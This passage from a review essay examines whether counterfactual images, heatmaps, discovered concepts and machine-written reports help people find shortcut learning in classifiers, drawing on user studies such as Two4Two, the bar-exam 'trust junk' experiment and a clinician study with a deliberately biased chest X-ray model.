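The background did change in the counterfactual images, but only slightly. Sixt and colleagues measured this with another network, trained to predict each attribute's value on pictures where no attribute was linked to the class. For each row of images, they took the difference between the highest and lowest predicted values of each attribute. The average difference was 0.662 for the legs, 0.624 for block shape, 0.440 for colour and 0.045 for the background.

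Twenty-nine participants wrote that they saw no change in the background and therefore considered it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change. Nine of them thought it was too slight to matter, while the other 12 took it as evidence that the background was relevant. One of these 12 wrote, "The background color changes in every case". Only 13 people in the group got the background wrong, so these 12 made nearly all of those mistakes. If they had answered correctly, the group's overall score would have been 88.4% instead of 84.5%.

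The size of the change does not fully explain what people noticed. The same measurements gave 0.186 for one of the animal's rotation angles and about 0.10 for its position, both larger than the change in the background, though each attribute has its own scale, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. A faint shift in background colour across five nearly identical pictures may be easier to see than a slight tilt of an animal whose legs are also moving.

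It seems odd that a step designed to change the score should alter something the score ignores. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving the legs changes the features in the direction $u_L$ and changing the background changes them in the direction $u_B$, where both directions have length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The network ignores the background, so $w^{\top} u_B = 0$. If these are the only two attributes, $w$ must have the form

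$$w = p\,(u_L - \cos\theta\; u_B)$$

for some number $p$. A step along $w$ therefore changes the background as well, unless the two directions are at right angles. With $\cos\theta = 0.07$, the background would change by 0.07 units for every unit of change in the legs.

In the real network, the average angle between a background change and $w$ was 89.7 degrees, so the background had almost no consistent effect on the score. Sixt and colleagues did not report the angle between the background and the legs, so the example is only a possible explanation. But it shows that an attribute can change in a counterfactual image even if the network doesn't use it.

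The amount of visible change also doesn't reliably show how much the network relies on a cue. Block shape changed almost as much as the legs, although the network relies on it only slightly. Anyone who ranked the cues by how much they changed would wrongly put shape ahead of colour. This mistake didn't affect the participants' scores because they only had to call each attribute relevant or irrelevant.

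Telling people to ignore faint changes would have helped in this study because all the cues the network used happened to change a lot. It would fail for a network that relied on something subtle, such as a slight difference in brightness. Looking at the direction of the change might work better. If the background became redder in some rows and bluer in others, the direction of the change would have no consistent relation to the score, so a viewer could dismiss it.

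### Would better counterfactual images solve the problem?

Sixt and colleagues conclude that researchers need counterfactuals that alter only relevant attributes. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender describe what a good counterfactual image needs:

- The change should be small, so that it mainly affects features that matter to the decision.
- The result should look like a realistic image from the same source. Otherwise the program may produce an adversarial example, in which barely visible noise changes the output and tells the viewer nothing.
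- People should be able to notice and understand the change.
- Several counterfactuals for one image should differ from each other and together cover all the features that matter.
- Each counterfactual should change only one thing, a property they call sparsity.

These requirements can conflict. For example, a very small change may be impossible to notice. The invertible network's images did fairly well on realism and visibility but were not sparse, because legs, colour and shape all changed together, along with a little of the background.

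Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe the same fault in other methods. These methods move an image's features straight across the boundary between two classes. If the classifier uses a weighted sum of features, that means moving along $w$. In their example, a classifier recognises blond hair in photographs where blond hair correlates with being female and wearing make-up. Crossing the boundary changes the person's hair and apparent gender together, so the viewer can't tell which one the classifier responds to. The researchers also point out that an earlier method for sparse counterfactuals can separate features only if they occupy different parts of the image. In Two4Two, animal colour and block shape occupy the same part.

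Their own method changes one component at a time. It uses a dictionary of directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in the feature space of a large pretrained network, each of which ideally stands for one property. A program moves the features along a single direction,

$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k,$$

and a second network draws the corresponding image. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of these features, the score changes by $\delta_k\, w^{\top} v_k$. If $v_k$ changes only the background and the classifier ignores the background, this product is zero, and the direction can never produce a counterfactual. The faint background changes that misled 12 people should then disappear.

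This depends on having directions that separate the properties. If somebody has labelled the properties in the training images, the program can align directions with the labels, but a shortcut that nobody has thought of won't have a label. Without labels, the program can choose the directions in which the features vary most, or learn a large set of directions with only a few active for any image. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the directions of greatest variation aren't guaranteed to have a meaning.

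Sparse counterfactuals can also miss mild shortcuts. Changing the colour alone flips about 7% of the Two4Two network's predictions, so for most animals no change of colour would turn a Peeky into a Stretchy. If a method showed only single changes that flip the prediction, it would mostly show the legs. The rows in the main study revealed colour to 82% of people because colour changed together with the legs. A better display might change colour alone and show how far the score moves, even if the prediction stays the same.

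Some methods produce more convincing pictures in a way that could hide a shortcut. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, generate counterfactual images with Stable Diffusion, a program that normally draws pictures from text. They penalise changes outside the main object. If $S$ is a mask with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere, one part of the penalty is

$$\big\|(1 - S)\odot(\tilde{x} - x)\big\|^2,$$

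where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. A change to the animal costs almost nothing, while a change to the snow behind it is expensive. For the wolf classifier, the program would therefore be pushed to redraw the dog even though the classifier responds to the snow.

Augustin and colleagues also asked people to judge the images. Participants rated 76.0% of the new images as realistic, compared with 40.4% for an earlier method, and said that 89.1% changed mainly the object, compared with 73.8%. They preferred the new images in 59.5% of comparisons and the old ones in 18.1%. These are good results for picture quality, but the question about the object gives a worse score to counterfactuals that correctly change the background, such as one for the wolf classifier that changes mainly the snow.

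The same paper also includes images that are much better suited to finding shortcuts. To make them, the program raises or lowers the activity of one internal unit and lets the background change. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activity added sand and lowering it removed sand. The crab itself hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. In another test, the program increased a feature linked to "great white shark" in a picture of a fireboat. The water surface changed and the classifier labelled the picture "great white shark", although the boat was still there and no shark had appeared.

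*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) presents another method that tries to avoid spurious changes. It criticises an earlier generator for adding dark patches to some women's chins when making them look older. The paper attributes the patches to a link between age and beards among the men in the data. If the classifier really uses signs of a beard to judge age, the patches are evidence of a shortcut, and a generator that suppresses them removes that evidence, even though its portraits look better. To find out whether the classifier uses the patches, researchers could add them to ordinary photographs and check whether its output changes.

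### Counterfactual images as a tool for repair

Researchers have also used counterfactual images to correct classifiers, with fairly good results. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. In this method, a teacher looks at each altered image and decides whether it still belongs to the original class. Suppose a classifier for smiling faces relies on a watermark. If an altered image has a stronger watermark but the person still isn't smiling, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the image goes into the training data. The classifier then learns from examples in which the watermark predicts the wrong label.

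The teacher only has to judge whether the person is smiling, not work out which cue the classifier uses. That is much easier than the task in the main study, and it means that a successful repair doesn't show that anyone has understood the shortcut. The teacher often isn't a person. Delzer and Bender explain that a second network without the bias can take the role, which makes large experiments practical. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* used such a network for most of its experiments and people for only a few. As a control, it included a teacher that accepted or rejected images at random, to check whether extra training images alone would help.

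This procedure would probably miss the colour shortcut in the rows from the invertible network. The legs also move in each row, so an animal at the Stretchy end really does look like a Stretchy, and the teacher would see nothing wrong. Sparse counterfactuals therefore matter for repair as well as for explanation.

A developer who already suspects a particular cue can test for it without anyone having to interpret the pictures. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests whether classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, rely on the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers set the link between view and disease in the training data to ten different strengths. A generator then redrew each test image in a different view, and a program compared the classifier's predictions for the original, the redrawn image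 and a randomly altered control. The comparison revealed a reliance on view that was not apparent from accuracy figures. Pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray tests for a shortcut in the same way, but changing the view requires a generator because no simple program can do it.

When nobody suspects a shortcut, people still have to look at the images, and computed measures of quality are a poor substitute for testing the images with people. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations for tables of data, such as descriptions of mushrooms. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of changed features. Across all the explanations, only one measure had a statistically significant, though weak, correlation with the overall rating (r = 0.307).

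The relationships also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, ratings had a negative correlation with the number of changed features, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fewer changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", so a lower rating meant a better explanation. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, the correlation would mean that participants preferred more changes. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could also have missed moderate relationships.

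Results for tables may not hold for images, and people can like an explanation without it helping them find a shortcut. A new generator would need its own test with people. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new method with the grid would cost about £1,400, which is little compared with the effort of developing a generator.

### Showing people what the network ignores

People could also see directly that an attribute doesn't matter. A display might show the same animal on backgrounds from red to blue, with nearly the same score each time. Researchers call this an alterfactual explanation, because it changes an input as much as possible while the output stays the same. *NoMatterXAI* produces such examples for text classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability for its answer to a text $x$, the program looks for an altered text $x^{*}$ that solves

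$$\max_{x^{*}}\; d(x, x^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(x) - f(x^{*})| \leq 0.05,$$

where $d$ measures how different the two texts are. The predicted class must also stay the same.

The program removes each word in turn to see how much the probability falls. It then replaces words with opposites, such as "she" with "he", starting with the least important words, as long as the altered text still meets the conditions and has a similar context. It found suitable texts for about 70% to 95% of inputs. Some are strange, such as one in which a comment that "makes no sense and is incoherent" becomes one that makes no sense and is coherent.

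For Two4Two, such examples might have reassured the 12 people who saw the background change, but they could also make a real cue look irrelevant. About 93% of colour changes leave the prediction the same, so a program could easily collect examples in which a blue animal turns red and remains a Peeky. Strictly limiting how far the score may move would help only a little, because changing the background often moves the score too. Only colour moves it in a consistent direction, and a viewer would have to compare many animals to see this.

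The user study in *NoMatterXAI* avoided the problem of single examples by summarising 500 texts in one percentage. Participants never saw the altered texts, so it remains unclear whether people can learn from the examples themselves. It is also unclear whether images would work as well as text.

### The group that did worse than guessing

The third group in the main study saw concepts that a program had found inside the network. One of the network's middle layers divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and represents each cell as a list of numbers. The program used matrix factorisation to approximate all these lists as weighted sums of ten patterns. Each pattern is a concept, and its weight in a cell shows how strongly the concept is present there. The researchers kept the five concepts that correlated most with the logit. For each concept, participants saw two rows of five images with the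 relevant regions highlighted, one row for each direction of the concept's effect.

The concepts correlated only weakly with the network's logit. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.34, so even the strongest concept accounted for only about 12% of the logit's variation. Sixt and colleagues decided against columns labelled "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" because some Stretchies would have appeared on the Peeky side.

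Participants in this group answered 32.2% of the questions correctly according to the table of results, or 31.7% according to the text. Either figure is worse than guessing or giving the same answer to every question. They called the used cues relevant 37% of the time and the ignored ones 75%. Their sensitivity was about −1.0, meaning they tended to give the wrong answer rather than no clear answer. With 295 answers, chance can't plausibly explain a score this far below 50%.

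The written justifications explain part of this. Many people expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and the researchers counted 38 such comments. One participant reasoned that if the legs mattered, only the legs and the nearby part of the spine should be highlighted, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Anyone who reasons this way will call the legs irrelevant. Others counted how often they saw evidence for a feature, which doesn't help much if the same region contains several features. One participant noticed that some rows highlighted the animal but not the background, and concluded that the cue could be colour, shape or rotation.

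These reasons account for missed cues, but they don't explain why 81% of the group called the background relevant. The participant who noticed that the highlighting left out the background had good reason to call it irrelevant. The appendix describes the method, questions and planned analysis in detail but doesn't explain the reversed pattern either. Perhaps the highlighted regions often extended beyond the animal, or the five concepts picked out changes in pose and background. A mistake in scoring this group could also produce such a result. If somebody had accidentally swapped "relevant" and "irrelevant", the true score would be 67.8%. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the published percentages. Checking the individual answers would settle it.

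Either way, the concepts didn't help people more than the grid did, since 67.8% would still be 13 points below the grid group's score. The result is much weaker evidence against discovered concepts in general, because the study tested one way of finding them, in one layer of an unusual network, and the concepts it found were only loosely related to the score.

Other displays require less interpretation. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, participants who looked at image patches could also open three full images with the concept's location marked. For a second model, the concepts were words, and the researchers had added some suspicious ones to the list. Participants marked the words that seemed irrelevant to the object. Because the display listed the concepts that the model relied on, they didn't have to work out what a highlighted region meant or whether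 the model used it.

Bender and colleagues combine discovered concepts with counterfactual images, which addresses two of the difficulties in the main study. A program changes one concept at a time and ranks the concepts by how often the change flips the classifier's prediction, so concepts only loosely related to the output should rank low. The viewer then sees each concept as pairs of images before and after the change, instead of as a highlighted region. They tested this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Sorting the concepts by how strongly they were active in the images put "trains" first, which doesn't help explain the difference because it applies to both classes. The new ranking revealed two shortcuts, graffiti and rail tracks, which ranked below a concept related to the body of the car.

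The image pairs also showed where the names that another program had given the concepts were misleading. The name "bin" suggests a shortcut, but that concept changed the body of the car, which is a good reason to call something a freight car. The concept "tracks" responded to a central view along a track receding into the distance, not to rails wherever they appeared. Someone who read only the name might have tested the classifier by adding rails to the foreground, seen no effect and wrongly concluded that it didn't use tracks as a shortcut.

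## Would more accurate, fuller or written explanations solve the problem?

If scattered highlights and misleading concept names hold people back, more accurate heatmaps, displays with more information, or program-written descriptions of what the network seems to rely on might fix the problem. Researchers have tested accuracy and the amount of information in controlled experiments with people, but they have tested written descriptions mostly by computer.

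### Shifting the highlight

Colin and colleagues found that more faithful heatmap methods were not more useful to people, but those methods also produced maps that looked very different. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the accuracy of the explanations while keeping their appearance the same.

Their participants saw curves instead of photographs. Each curve wandered randomly over 200 points, and a program had added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B anywhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly pick out the added one without help. They got a coloured highlight that looked like an ordinary feature attribution. For one group, the highlight sat on the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with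 the feature.

The researchers used no trained model but presented the classes as an AI's decisions, so they knew exactly what each decision depended on. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, predicted the decision for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. The highlight stayed visible during the test, but its location was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the answer.

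| Highlight correct | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with the 70% highlight than with the fully correct one (95% CI 7.0 to 22.2), and 8.1 points lower than with the 85% highlight (95% CI 1.9 to 14.2). It hardly changed between the 70% and 55% highlights. The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would matter, and the data ruled out a drop that large here.

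The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. With the spread the researchers observed, a study would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6.6-point drop. The uncertainty matters because differences between real heatmap methods could easily be of this size.

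Baer and colleagues see signs of an accuracy threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. The lack of a further fall in scores is weak evidence for this, because people with the 70% highlight scored only 4.4 points above chance. Scores in the two lowest groups also varied only slightly more than if everyone had tossed a coin for each of the 20 curves, which would give a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so most people in both groups were probably guessing.

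It's surprising that a 70% overlap did so much damage. A person who already knew the rule would still see most of the peak under the highlight or just beside it, so the shift probably made the rule harder to learn. A highlight shifted to the right of a peak shows more of the falling side, and one shifted to the left shows more of the rising side. Because the direction was random, the same class would look like a fall on one curve and a rise on the next. A heatmap that misses in a consistent direction might do less harm, or it might make people more likely to learn a wrong rule.

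People were also largely unaware that the explanation had not helped them. In the group with the 70% highlight, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with the 55% highlight, compared with 59% in the group with the correct highlight. In the 70% and 55% groups, people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with their accuracy.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

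Even with a perfect highlight, many people performed near chance, although 23 of the 51 in that group predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly. A highlight shows where to look, but the viewer must still work out that a peak means one class and a valley the other. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlight, for instance by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas.

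Of the 23 accurate predictors in the group with the perfect highlight, 12 named the right rule. Nine described a different one, such as a trend or the amount of variation, and two named none. Luck is unlikely to explain their accuracy, since a guesser gets 16 or more out of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. The nine had learned something that helped them predict the AI, but their answers would have misled a reader about what it used.

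This is a serious problem with using forward simulation to test whether people can find shortcuts. Anyone who wants to remove a shortcut has to know what it is. A developer who can predict a classifier's mistakes but wrongly attributes them to the animal's pose will collect the wrong new photographs. In this experiment, 23 people would have passed a prediction test, nearly twice as many as could also name the cue.

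Conversely, of the 17 people who named the right rule with the 85% highlight, 9 predicted fewer than 16 decisions correctly. These 9 would have failed a prediction test with a pass mark of 16, even though they could have told a developer what to look for.

Some of the nine descriptions may be wrong because curves are hard to put into words. A person who wrote that the line "goes up" in the highlighted part may have meant the peak. Two people who scored the answers independently disagreed on 27 of 200 before discussing them. Snow has a familiar name, so the gap between predicting and naming should be smaller for the wolf classifier, and this doubt applies less to Colin and colleagues' Grad-CAM result.

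The simulated AI had no shortcut and always gave the right answer for the right reason, so a correct explanation of the AI also fit the task. When a network does use a shortcut, a correct explanation of it looks wrong for the task. Baer and colleagues suggest testing this case next. People might learn more easily from a highlight on the snow because it is so odd, or they might dismiss it as an error in the heatmap.

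### True information about the wrong things

A designer who worries that a display leaves too much out may want to add to it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani deliberately tested the addition of "trust junk", a term borrowed from earlier work for material that makes people trust a model without helping them judge it.

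Researchers used records of about 20,000 people who had taken the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and everybody else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. The 28 people in the baseline group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. Another 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this along with charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the added information was true.

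People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. When they misjudged a candidate, they had followed the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. With only 28 people, the baseline share has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The fairness ratings are also less clear than the trust scores. People in the two fuller conditions rated the model as fairer across races (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9), but the ratings for gender, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

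Nobody in any group fully worked out the rule, and only three people named part of it. Plain inspection did poorly too, because the baseline display showed little more than inputs and predictions. But the participants' job was to judge candidates, and they saw only eight. People trying to find the rule, with 50 candidates sorted by prediction, would probably have done better.

For the similar candidates, the researchers displayed the real exam results but not the model's predictions. Most Black men in the data had passed, so the real results concealed the model's prediction that all of them would fail. If the display had shown predictions instead, every Black man among the similar candidates would have had a "fail" and everybody else a "pass". It is easy to make the same mistake with images by showing similar photographs with their true labels, which describe the dataset, instead of the network's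 outputs, which show what the network does.

Correll and colleagues chose additions that gave no help with judging fairness, so the experiment doesn't show that fuller explanations are bad in general. They added the charts and the neighbours together, so we can't tell which raised trust. The data were tables of facts about people, and the model was a single "if" statement, not a neural network. A shortcut in an image classifier would be harder to describe, though perhaps easier to spot than two entries in a long profile.

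### Information about the cue itself

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports experiments in which clearer information had the opposite effect. The 818 participants, mostly without expertise in machine learning, looked at seven decisions by a model that recommended loans and favoured men. The model used five facts about each applicant, including sex, and one comparison showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations. Most groups saw a different display of how much each fact had contributed.

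Across six popular displays, people who understood the model better trusted it less (r = −0.28). A statistical analysis of their answers suggests that this was because they saw more bias in it. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these give a fall of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. With perceived bias held constant, comprehension had almost no connection with trust.

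To test cause and effect, the researchers showed participants graphs from which they could estimate each fact's influence, and gave half of the participants the exact values too. With the exact values, comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher, perceived bias was 0.22 higher and trust was 0.26 lower. The researchers report p < 0.001 for all three, but with about 75 people per group, a difference of 0.22 would normally have a p-value of around 0.18. The analysis probably counted each person's seven sets of answers as coming from seven people. The gain in comprehension is large enough to remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the effects on perceived bias and trust may not be.

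This experiment also used only the biased model, and explicit numbers next to the word "sex" might make people suspicious of any model. In a separate experiment, people who saw a fairer model perceived less bias (by 0.33) and trusted it more (by 0.44), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But some participants thought the fairer model was discriminatory just because sex and age were on the list. Testing both models with and without the exact values would show whether the values improve people's judgement or only make them more likely to see bias.

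Another comparison fits the results on trust junk. The researchers made one display more complicated by adding graphs of what would happen if a fact changed, and made the other simpler by removing its axes. People with the complicated version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although they understood it almost equally well. Even accurate, relevant additions like these graphs can distract people from a problem.

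These studies suggest that adding information helps if it shows the influence of the shortcut cue, and can do harm if it hides it. This is hard to apply when nobody knows what the shortcut is. The loan display could print a number for sex because sex was one of five named inputs. A photograph has thousands of pixels and no input called "snow", so a designer can't simply print the snow's contribution.

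### Turning pictures into words

A program can try to name the feature a network uses. When a heatmap covers a whole animal, it doesn't show whether the network uses the animal's colour or its shape, but a written sentence can specify which. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes such sentences without access to the training data, which would suit an engineer who has only the finished network.

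The system starts with a sentence that has blanks in it, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The language model BERT fills in the blanks, and an image generator draws the result. The classifier then scores the picture. The system adjusts a list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words, so that later pictures get a higher score for the class under investigation. For a class $c$, it tries to make

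$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = -\log f_c\big(d(e(t))\big)$$

as small as possible. Here $t$ is the completed sentence, $e$ turns it into numbers for the generator $d$, and $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for the class. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, this quantity falls from about 2.3 to 0.1. A second term favours words that have worked well so far, because the training is unstable without it.

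For a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds, the system found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. All eight words describe the background, which is the known shortcut in that dataset. To produce a full report, the system collects 50 generated pictures that the classifier assigns to a class. One language model describes each picture in a sentence, and another reads the descriptions and writes a report that ends with a verdict on whether the class is biased. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a similar system that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It found, for example, a classifier that recognises daisies by the background vegetation instead of the flower.

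Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, start from feature attributions instead of generated examples. Their program cuts a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, masks random selections of them and estimates how much each piece matters to the classifier, much as LIME does with patches of a photograph. It keeps roughly the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six language models that accept sound then describe what is left. Another language model condenses each model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts, and a concept is kept if it appears in at least three of the six sets.

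The researchers tested this on five pairs of sounds, such as applause with laughter and birdsong with wind. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the two sounds occurred together and another on recordings without the second sound. To check which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, they measured performance without the accompanying sound. It fell by 8 to 27 points for four pairs but did not fall for barking dogs with a ticking clock, so that classifier had apparently ignored the clock.

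The program named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and female speech, which it called "speaking". It produced only "Continuous Sound" for the wind. It did not mention the clock, and Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms.

This is a good result, but the comparison with the clean classifiers is weaker than it looks. The researchers apparently explained those classifiers with recordings that contained no laughter, so the program would have been unlikely to find any. A better control would run the program on randomly chosen pieces of the recordings with laughter. If "laughter" still came up, the program would be describing the recordings rather than the classifier. The clock is somewhat reassuring, although a quiet clock is easy to miss.

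Whether there were no false alarms also depends on what counts as one. For the clean applause classifier, the surviving concepts included "Beep" and "Explosion". The researchers attribute the beeps to pieces of music that the program had cut off abruptly, and the explosions to the dense noise of clapping. Someone without their knowledge of the recordings might have searched for explosions in them.

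### Do readers discover the shortcut or only agree with the report?

The developers of the audio program intend people to inspect its concepts but did not test this. Carnemolla and colleagues had 100 paid online workers rate four reports on networks that sort faces into people in their twenties and people in their fifties. The researchers had trained one network on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older group, and another on balanced data. The average rating was 4.01 out of 5.

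The rating doesn't measure whether participants could discover a bias, because they learned what it was from the question. For instance, they read that the training data contained too many men and had to rate whether the report correctly identified the gender bias. This only required comparing the report with a fact they had been given. They didn't have to find the bias, decide whether there was one, or distinguish it from other suspected biases.

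The report on the younger group in the biased network lists a bias towards certain skin tones, then a bias towards idealised facial features, and only then the planted bias, as a "slight focus" on male subjects. It got the highest average rating of the four reports, 4.20. A reader who knew about the planted bias could find it in third place and approve, but one who didn't would be left with three suspected biases, of which the planted one was the most tentative. The language model may have mentioned skin tones because it was instructed to describe the ethnicity of any person in a picture.

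Testing whether people can discover the bias themselves would need only small changes to the study. Participants could read the reports for both networks without any hint, choose the network with the planted bias and name the cue. Another group could look at the 50 generated pictures without a report, since the report might omit something people would notice in the pictures. We can't predict from the ratings how either group would do.

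### Checking the named cue

One clear advantage of a written cue over a heatmap is that people can test the cue directly by adding it to pictures, as with the hospital tag.

Carnemolla and colleagues did a version of this for 30 classes of ordinary photographs. They added the most prominent cue from each report to the image generator's prompt and counted how many of 100 new pictures the classifier assigned to the class. The average share rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with increases for 20 classes and decreases for 3. For rifles, adding the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 points, so that cue was probably a mistake.

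The check shows that most of the cues are related to the class, but not that the classifier uses them as shortcuts. Adding words to the instruction changes the whole picture, including the object. "Space bar" on its own produced pictures that the classifier recognised only 6% of the time, perhaps because the phrase alone didn't lead the generator to draw part of a keyboard. Any cue that did so would raise the score, even if the classifier used no shortcuts. Editing an existing picture so that only the cue changes would be a much better test.

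Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, make testing part of the search for shortcuts. Their agent is a language model that can run the classifier and generate and edit pictures. It proposes a cue, tests it and writes down a conclusion. Another program then creates two sets of pictures of the object, one with the cue and one without. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, the agent looks at the exceptions and starts again, up to ten times. For a teddy-bear detector, it first concluded that the model responded to educational settings, then narrowed this down to a child playing with the bear.

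The researchers built 130 test models with known habits by combining an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score if, for example, the bird isn't on a beach. The agent's descriptions improved with further rounds of testing. It also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. But because the test models are hand-built, their habits may be more clear-cut than those of trained networks.

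The audio program doesn't test its concepts this way. The researchers did compare recordings with and without laughter, but they did so to establish the ground truth for a cue they already knew about. Nobody changed the recordings to find out whether the clean applause classifier really responded to beeps.

The most thorough check is in *UNMASK*, which works on text. A language model reads training examples and writes each suspected cue as a small computer program, such as one that looks for "no", "not" or "never" in the second of two sentences. The system runs these programs on the data and keeps the cues that are reliably associated with a label. For each remaining cue, a language model rewrites texts to remove it without changing the correct answer. The small program confirms that the cue has gone, and another language model checks the meaning. When people inspected 100 of the accepted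 rewrites, 94 still had the same correct answer. The effect of a cue is the average of

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the cue and $x$ is the original text. If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after the word "not" disappears, $\Delta p$ is −0.10.

On the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, the search narrowed 625 candidate shortcuts to ten. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained model. Both models learned the task from the same data, so a list of shortcuts based only on patterns in that data would have been the same for both, and wrong for at least one model.

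A cue that fails the test may still be harmful. Of the ten cues, the one that failed for both models had the strongest association with its label, and removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation, a confirmed cue (7.9 points). It probably failed because only about 1% of the contradictions contain it, which leaves too few texts for a reliable result. The system often removes several cues in one rewrite, so the measured effect of a single cue may be too large.

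It is harder to do this with images, where Li and colleagues have to trust an image generator to change only the cue.

Their agent also stops once its description separates high scores from low ones well enough. For the Two4Two network, the position of the legs would do that immediately. The agent could then correctly report that the network relies on the legs, and stop before investigating the colour.

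## Do the results hold for experts and real tasks?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of what the pictures showed, so the results might underestimate what explanations can do for experts. A person who has never studied a chest X-ray can't tell whether a highlighted patch has any medical meaning, but a doctor ought to become suspicious if a heatmap for pneumonia marks the bones instead of the lungs. Senior radiologists surveyed in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) named bias from training data as a main concern, but the survey did not establish whether explanations can reveal it.

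### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in JAMA with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians saw the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they first judged two cases without AI, then six with an AI model's predictions, and then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

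Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Chance decided which clinicians saw heatmaps (226 people) and which saw only the predictions (231 people). Without any AI, they made 73.0% of the diagnoses correctly. The table shows how their accuracy changed from there, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

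| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

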